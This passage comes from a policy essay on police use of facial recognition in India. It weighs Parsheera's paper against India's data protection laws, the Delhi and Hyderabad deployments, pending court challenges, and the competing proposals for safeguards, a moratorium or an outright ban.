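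Parsheera illustrates the effect with a peaceful protest. Suppose officials issue an order under section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which let them prohibit gatherings. Anyone who assembles anyway contravenes the order, even if they are peaceful, and the exemption applies because the police are investigating a contravention. Under section 91 of the same code, the police can demand any "document or other thing" they need, and they can compare faces in the crowd with student cards, driving licences and passport records. The police can therefore identify an entire crowd without acting in bad faith, since each step follows from the text of a law.

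An exemption from data protection law arguably does not give the police any power to scan a crowd, and Parsheera accepts that the Constitution still applies. She argues that a statute requiring necessity and proportionality would oblige officers to justify each use as they went along. Without one, a protester has to discover that the police used the software, then persuade a court that the use was unconstitutional. The Bombay ruling therefore helps only people who learn of a scan and challenge it in court.

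### What Parliament has changed since

The government withdrew the PDP Bill in August 2022, and a year later Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023. The new Act applies to government bodies as well as companies, which addresses Parsheera's objection about "body corporates", at least formally. But most of the Act's duties are not due to begin until May 2027, 18 months after the government issued the rules in November 2025.

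The Act does not resolve her objection to the exemptions. When the police process data to prevent or investigate an offence or a contravention of any law, they are exempt from most of its duties, including those on consent and erasure, although they must still take reasonable security measures. The central government can exempt agencies entirely on grounds that include public order. Parliament did not restore the requirement of necessity and proportionality. The Act also protects facial data less than the bill would have in one respect, because it has no separate category of sensitive data. Her protest example therefore still applies almost unchanged. The criminal procedure code that replaced the old one in July 2024 keeps both of the powers on which the example depends.

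The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 goes further towards meeting her objection on legality. It lets police take photographs, fingerprints, iris scans and other measurements from convicts and people they arrest, and a magistrate can order anyone to provide them for an investigation. The NCRB may keep the records for 75 years, process them and share them with police forces. If a court acquits someone who has no earlier conviction, the NCRB must normally destroy that person's records once any appeals are over.

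So a database of arrested people's photographs now has a statutory basis, which a Cabinet note could not provide. However, the Act does not mention scanning crowds or searching passport photographs. Keeping a record for 75 years also raises a new proportionality problem, particularly when the offence was minor.

### Delhi's system, from missing children to protesters

The most sympathetic use of facial recognition by Indian police is tracing missing children, which the Delhi High Court directed the city's police to do in April 2018. The police compared photographs of missing children with those of more than 45,000 children living in children's homes, and reportedly identified close to 3,000. The court later complained about the software, which makes that number doubtful.

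Suppose the reported result is roughly right. The search had a very strong aim and a judge's authorisation, and comparing so many photographs by hand would have taken far longer. Parsheera calls the result "certainly a positive outcome". She then asks whether the police would keep the data of the children who did not match, about 42,000 on these figures, and whether officers could use it for other purposes, including criminal investigations years later.

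The search may still have been justified despite those questions. To reunite a child with a family, the police had to compare the photographs, but they did not have to keep the unmatched data afterwards. A court could therefore approve the search and still find that the lack of retention rules failed the test. The episode is evidence against the view that police facial recognition can never be proportionate, but it also supports Parsheera's demand for limits on each use.

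According to Inc42's *IFF Sends Legal Notice To Govt For Surveillance Using Facial Recognition*, the Delhi Police acquired the software in March 2018 to find missing children, but by December 2019 they were using it at a rally by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. They were also filming protests against a new citizenship law. Riots broke out in Delhi in early 2020. Nachiappan's *AI and Facial Recognition in India* (2020) recounts that in March the home minister, Amit Shah, told Parliament that the government had used facial recognition to find those responsible. The 2018 order was about children, so it could not authorise the use of facial recognition at the rally or after the riots, though investigating a deadly riot is a far better reason to search for someone than their presence at a rally.

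In June and July 2026, tens of thousands of students gathered at Jantar Mantar, a protest ground in Delhi, after the authorities voided a medical entrance exam because of a leak. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, by the journalists Inzamam and Kar (2026), describes a police van there with eight cameras that matched faces to police databases in real time. The Pioneer's *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar* (2026) reports that police also placed four facial recognition units at key entry and exit points. Police sources told the newspaper that they were looking for wanted criminals and known offenders who might "infiltrate the protest".

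Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that the police defended this in an affidavit to the Supreme Court in August. They called the deployment legitimate and proportionate, and denied that the system created profiles of everyone present. They said that between 20 and 26 July it had identified 2,873 people with criminal records, 92 of whom were linked to more than ten cases each.

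This defence is partly sound. Deleting the faces of people who do not match would reduce the intrusion, and a watchlist limited to serious offences is better than a search of every driving licence in Delhi. But the police claim that the technology captures only the faces of people already booked for offences cannot be literally true. The software has to turn a face into a template before it can tell whether the person is on the watchlist, so the police can at most promise not to keep the data of people who are not on it.

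The number of identifications also does little to support the police's case. A person with a criminal record may not be wanted for anything, and the police said that the system holds details of accused people, who may never have been convicted. Such people have the same right to protest peacefully as everyone else. To show that the scan was necessary, the police would need to say how many of the 2,873 people they had grounds to arrest, or what disorder they prevented by finding them.

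### The cases now before the courts

A.A. Rahim, a member of Parliament from the Communist Party of India (Marxist), petitioned the Supreme Court against the surveillance at Jantar Mantar. He claims that the police acted "without the sanction of any law, rule or published safeguard" (Chatterjee, *CPI(M) MP moves Supreme Court against use of facial recognition tech*). He argues that neither the police's standing orders on protests nor the 2022 Identification Act permits biometric surveillance of an assembly (The Pioneer, *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest*, 2026). He also cites a police reply to a freedom-of-information request as confirmation that nobody had assessed the technology's effect on privacy, and claims that the police once described it as a tool for tracing missing people and identifying the dead.

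Rahim seems to have the better argument on legality. The police told the court that they hold offenders' biometrics under statutory provisions, and the 2022 Act supports that. This answer accounts for a wanted person's photograph being in the database, but it doesn't identify any legal authority for scanning a student who has never been arrested.

The court may first consider whether people can expect privacy in public. On 3 November 2026 it issued notice, which requires the other side to respond, on a plea against facial surveillance at designated protest sites. Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked what counts as a reasonable expectation of privacy in a public place, according to the legal reporter Debby Jain (2026), in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?* If protesters have no such expectation about their faces, the police may not have to justify the scan. That outcome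 would be difficult to defend because the 2017 ruling recognised privacy in public spaces. Being seen also differs in practice from being identified, since anyone at Jantar Mantar could look at a student's face but very few could name the student.

An older case began in May 2021, when police in Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana state, stopped the activist S.Q. Masood on the street, told him to take off his mask and photographed him. He petitioned the Telangana High Court, which issued notice to the state in January 2022. Researchers for Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan Hyderabad* collected dozens of videos, filmed between November 2019 and July 2021, that appeared to show similar incidents. Masood's case is an unusually good test of Parsheera's argument about the burden on citizens because he knew the police had taken his picture, while people scanned by a camera from a distance may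 never find out.

Police forces have kept expanding their systems despite the litigation. In October 2026 the Telangana police launched a mobile facial recognition app backed by more than 980,000 photographs (Crow's Nest, *Telangana police launch facial recognition*, 2026). The Delhi Police are planning AI-equipped riot vans and a network of facial recognition cameras (McConvey, *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions*, 2026). In Mumbai, a 21-billion-rupee upgrade will add facial recognition to the city's CCTV network by February 2027 (Hindustan Times, *Mumbai CCTV network to get AI upgrade with facial recognition*, 2026), three months before most duties under the 2023 Act are due to begin.

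## Safeguards, a moratorium or a ban, and how the paper was used

Parsheera's recommendations would apply while an agency or company is still deciding whether to adopt facial recognition. A court, by contrast, can stop an unlawful use of the technology only after someone challenges it, often long after the police have bought the system.

### The safeguards

Parsheera argues that a robust data protection law must be in place before the state or private firms adopt any facial recognition. A law like the PDP Bill would provide basic protections, including explicit consent, transparency duties and limits on reusing data for new purposes.

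Parsheera did not think a data protection law could be enough, even without its exemptions for the police. Such a law imposes duties on whoever uses personal data, such as the police force or airport that operates a system, but doesn't compel the company that built the software to reveal how well it works. She wanted developers and vendors to disclose their models, training data and rates of false positives and false negatives, so that outsiders could check for errors and bias. She also complained that the people affected rarely knew where an agency got the photographs it searched, or why it chose a particular vendor.

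Compulsory independent testing could come before less urgent forms of disclosure. An outside tester can measure error rates without seeing the training data, as Jain and Parsheera did in their 2021 audit of four commercial tools, but they couldn't explain the errors. "I don't know if the bias is coming from the model or the data," Jain told Scroll.in. A developer needs that explanation to fix the software, but an agency deciding whether to buy it mainly needs the error rates. Vendors would also have less reason to resist testing than a demand to publish their models.

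Resistance to disclosure is likely. Jauhar (2021), in *Indian Law Enforcement's Ongoing Usage of Automated Facial Recognition Tech*, recalls that IBM, citing intellectual property, refused to reveal what data it had used for its facial recognition software. Police forces can be just as secretive. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, the Indian think tank where Jauhar works, sent freedom-of-information requests to the police in Hyderabad, Delhi, Mumbai and Punjab between November 2020 and March 2021. Three of the four gave little information, and the centre could not learn who decides to use the technology. A disclosure rule would have to bind the police as well as their suppliers.

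Data protection law also leaves out many of the harms of facial recognition. In Parsheera's view, the PDP Bill dealt with data privacy and, to some extent, transparency, but not with wider threats to privacy, inaccurate results or bias. She therefore wants a framework for judging whether each use is suitable and proportionate, and for measuring its risks. For attendance at a rural school, an assessor might ask whether the device works during power cuts, whether a teacher with a paper register would do as well, and whether the time saved justifies storing children's facial data. A system that doesn't work during power cuts could be rejected for that reason alone, without considering privacy.

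Parsheera's summary does not settle who should make these judgments. An agency that assesses its own purchase has a stake in the result. Singh, Kansra and colleagues (2022), a study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, raise a similar problem about audits in *Recommendations and Suggestions on the NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*. They argue that an auditor needs an identified client, an agreed standard and someone to pay. They add that internal audits tend to protect the organisation, and that India had no equivalent of the American NIST tests. Until those arrangements exist, independent testing depends on researchers who choose to do it.

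### Whether she called for a moratorium

A moratorium halts use for a set time or until stated conditions are met, while a ban is indefinite. Parsheera calls for neither in her summary, and Scroll.in attributes neither to her in its account of the paper.

It is more accurate to describe Parsheera as setting a precondition for adoption than as calling for a moratorium. Her demand that a law come first would work much like a conditional moratorium on new systems, but she does not say whether police forces and airports should switch off the systems they already had. Read strictly, her condition would also have prevented the Delhi search for missing children, which she welcomed.

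Whether India has now met that precondition depends on what counts as "robust". The government could argue that the 2023 Act meets it, or will once the Act is fully in force. The Act probably falls short by Parsheera's standards, because it keeps the broad police exemption she objected to. Such a loosely worded precondition would be hard to enforce, since each side could decide for itself when the law was good enough.

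### A halt until there is a law

On 19 March 2020, prompted by the home minister's statement about the Delhi riots, the Internet Freedom Foundation wrote to the home and law ministries, asking that central and state governments stop using facial recognition. It proposed a three-year moratorium and a public consultation, according to its *IFF proposes a three year moratorium on the use of Facial Recognition* (2020).

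Internet Freedom Foundation's *Lessons from the International Debate on Facial Recognition* makes its best argument about timing. Drawing on India's experience with Aadhaar, it warns that regulating a system after its introduction is extremely difficult. A police force that has bought cameras, trained officers and built a database has strong reasons to defend the system, and legislators may end up writing rules to fit what the police already do.

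The number of systems grew quickly. In 2021 Scroll.in reported that the foundation had tracked 64 facial recognition systems in use or in preparation, at an estimated cost of 1,248 crore (12.48 billion) rupees. Jain and Parsheera put the tracker's total at 75 by December, though some of that increase may reflect better tracking.

A British case shows why waiting for a specific law might be worthwhile. In 2019 the High Court held that existing law allowed South Wales Police to use facial recognition, a ruling the Internet Freedom Foundation discusses. The police lost on appeal in August 2020, as Jauhar also notes. General privacy law had not settled whom officers could look for or where they could deploy the cameras, and the Court of Appeal found that the rules left them too much discretion over both.

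The weakness of the foundation's proposal was its fixed term. A three-year moratorium starting in March 2020 would have ended in March 2023, five months before Parliament passed the data protection Act and more than four years before most of the Act's duties are due to take effect. The police could have waited for the moratorium to end and resumed using facial recognition under much the same law.

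Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by proposing that the halt last until a statute authorised facial recognition. Until then, nobody in India would use it for any purpose, and afterwards every kind of use would need legal authorisation. Their strongest argument is that the executive may not interfere with people's liberties unless a law authorises it. This argument applies however accurate the software is and does not require proof that a particular system has done harm.

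But that principle restrains the state, and a halt on "all purposes" would also cover a person unlocking their own phone. San Francisco had a smaller version of this problem. According to the Internet Freedom Foundation, the city banned official use of facial recognition, then had to amend the ban so that employees could unlock their government iPhones.

The university group added a second condition for the police, that the halt last until the systems were 100% accurate. This would amount to a ban, because no known system is that accurate. If a perfect system did appear, the halt would end just when the software had become most effective for surveillance, the danger Parsheera described. Elsewhere in the same submission, the group writes that no error rate is acceptable and that India must ban the technology. The demands for a statute, perfect accuracy and a ban are inconsistent with one another,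 and the demand for a statute is the easiest to defend.

Jauhar quotes Michelle Bachelet, then the United Nations human rights chief, who called for a much narrower moratorium, covering facial recognition at peaceful protests until states met conditions including transparency, oversight and human rights checks. Her proposal would have stopped the scanning at Jantar Mantar without affecting airports or the search for missing children.

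### The case for a ban

In January 2020, a month after Parsheera's paper appeared, Aneja and Chamuah of the Indian group Tandem Research argued in *We Need to Ban Facial Recognition Altogether, Not Just Regulate Its Use* that the technology's harms would far outweigh its benefits even with adequate safeguards and perfect accuracy.

Their main concern is that people who know the police can identify every face in a crowd may stay away from protests or avoid associations. Nobody arrests or even questions these people, so a court has no separate violation to examine. They argue that limiting the police to a few approved uses would not help much, because the system would still need everyone's facial data and people would grow used to it. They point out that police in Delhi had already used software meant for missing children on protesters, which in their view shows "the folly of searching for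 the good use-cases".

Parsheera recognised that surveillance can discourage speech and assembly, but this harm is difficult to weigh under her approach, because someone assessing whether a system is proportionate would struggle to count the people who stayed at home. Assessing each system separately makes this worse. Cameras at a station, in a market and outside a university might each pass the assessment, yet together leave a person with few places to go unidentified.

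Still, the argument supports a narrower ban than the one Aneja and Chamuah want. It applies well to live cameras in public places, but a phone that checks its owner's face needs nobody else's data, and a detective searching photographs of convicted people does not need the whole population's. Aneja and Chamuah reply that convenient uses make surveillance seem normal. They may be right, but they rely on social theory and offer no evidence that people who unlock their phones by face become more willing to accept police cameras.

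The Internet Freedom Foundation, which had proposed a moratorium, later also came to support a ban. In a forum thread, its staff explained that after internal discussion and talks with civil society groups abroad, they had concluded that the use of facial recognition "cannot be allowed under any circumstance". A reader pointed out that the foundation's petition still asked for a halt only until Parliament passed a law with safeguards. The staff replied that they meant a general privacy law, and that facial recognition would fail any test in such a law. Amnesty International describes the foundation's demand as a ban on use by government bodies, the police and security agencies, which is easier to justify than a ban in all circumstances.

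### Regulated use

Researchers at the IDFC Institute, which had set up the network that published Parsheera's paper, preferred to let the police proceed in stages. In a summary republished by Artha Global, they call reliance on the technology in India "premature" but say it could help the police prevent and investigate crime, give them more autonomy in their work and perhaps reduce "third-degree methods", meaning the torture of suspects. They would have the authorities first define and limit each purpose and the data it needs, then train officers and establish independent oversight.

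The institute's researchers were closer to the supporters of a halt than this may suggest. Artha Global's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement in India* (2021) describes their paper as offering solutions that the authorities must implement before wide-scale deployment. The two groups disagree about limited use in the meantime. Under the researchers' plan, the police could have a working system before anyone independent was watching them, as happened in Delhi.

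NITI Aayog also favoured regulation. It chose facial recognition as the first test of its seven principles for responsible AI. This work, done with the Vidhi Centre, produced *Responsible AI for All* (2022) and a further study (NITI Aayog, 2024). NITI Aayog's best argument, which Singh and colleagues quote, is that rules should consider the risks and benefits of each kind of application. Parsheera reasons similarly when she assesses each use in its context. But she also wanted to look beyond data protection law for ways to make vendors disclose information, whereas the 2022 paper proposed internal ethics committees and described some of its measures as "self-regulatory, light touch".

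The Internet Freedom Foundation objected that the 2022 paper did not deal properly with the police, who were then running at least 29 facial recognition projects, according to Save Our Privacy's *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper*. The objection is strong because NITI Aayog tested its principles on Digi Yatra, where passengers enrol and can at least formally decline. Safeguards built around enrolment and consent do little for someone the police scan in a crowd.

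Vidhi's researchers did address policing elsewhere. Jauhar and Vipra (2022) discussed S.Q. Masood's case in Hyderabad in *Addressing Constitutional Challenges in Use of Facial Recognition Technology* and urged the Telangana government to consider legislation regulating facial recognition. Policing is a state responsibility under India's Constitution, so a state could limit its own police force's use of the technology without waiting for Parliament.

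### What a halt would cost the police

The main objection to any halt is that the police would lose a useful tool. If facial recognition helps find rioters or return missing children to their families, stopping it for three years would harm people, and supporters of a moratorium have to weigh that harm.

The size of the loss depends on what the police could achieve without the software. Jauhar wrote in 2021 that whether the technology improves policing still needed "immediate and rigorous" research. The figures officials have offered since 2018 do not measure any improvement, because they count matches, and the police might have found some of the missing children by other means. The software probably helps most where the alternative is slowest, as in the search for missing children.

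The suggestion that facial recognition might reduce torture also needs evidence. Officers who have a photographic match may feel less need for a confession, but they may press an innocent suspect harder if they trust a false match.

Supporters of a halt cannot show that it would do little harm, and a complete halt could make the harm harder to discover. The police could learn a good deal without scanning anyone new by running the software on closed cases and comparing its results with what detectives found. A sensible moratorium would allow such tests. It could also exempt court-approved searches for missing children, if the police deleted the photographs of children who did not match.

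The objection is much weaker with those exceptions. It still counts against halting all searches of criminal records for a known suspect, where the intrusion is smaller and the benefit more plausible. It is weakest when applied to live scanning at protests, where the Delhi Police have yet to show a benefit.

### Who has used the paper

The journalist Karishma Mehrotra gave the fullest press account of Parsheera's paper in a 2021 Scroll.in article about the audit. Mehrotra calls the paper comprehensive and reports its argument that the NCRB's tender failed the Supreme Court's privacy test, including the objection that people would neither know about nor consent to the use of their faces. Mehrotra also quotes Parsheera's 2019 question about whether better algorithms would be fairer or become "an even more potent tool for targeted mis-treatment and discrimination."

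Other writers used the paper mostly for background. Internet Freedom Foundation's *Problems with Facial Recognition Technology Operating in a Legal Vacuum* credits it with the three-step explanation of detection, extraction and recognition. Jauhar cites it on the threat to free speech and protest, on flaws in design and data, and for a figure about the spread of surveillance.

Parsheera writes that 85% of the countries in a Carnegie Endowment index, 64 out of 75, used facial recognition for surveillance. This is misleading because the index, by Steven Feldstein, covered 176 countries, and the 75 were only those that used some form of AI surveillance. The 64 countries are therefore about 36% of the total. Jauhar repeats the figure as "more than 80 percent" of the countries examined, and Scroll.in repeats it as 85% of 64 countries.

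Jain and Parsheera cite the paper in their audit for the range of uses of facial recognition in India, as part of the Indian literature critical of the technology, and for the claim that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. Because Parsheera co-wrote the audit, these citations show how she developed her own work but are weak evidence of its effect on others.

Jauhar and Vipra thank Parsheera for "detailed and invaluable inputs" in *Private Sector Provision of Facial Recognition Technology for Law Enforcement in India* (2021), Vidhi's third working paper on police use. This shows that she commented on a draft, not that they cited her paper. Parsheera had thanked Apar Gupta, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, for comments on her own draft. Her paper's known readers thus included people in a small circle of Indian technology-policy researchers who read one another's drafts.

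Later studies reached compatible conclusions. In 2021, the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, called for more public research and debate while the technology was still in early use. An Oregon law review article, *Use of Facial Recognition Technologies for Law Enforcement* (2025), compared India with Europe and the United States and found a regulatory vacuum in India. This agreement is weak evidence of Parsheera's influence, because anyone who looked for an Indian law on facial recognition would have found none.

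There is no known published criticism of the paper itself. Aneja and Chamuah challenge its approach most directly by arguing against regulation, but they do not mention Parsheera.
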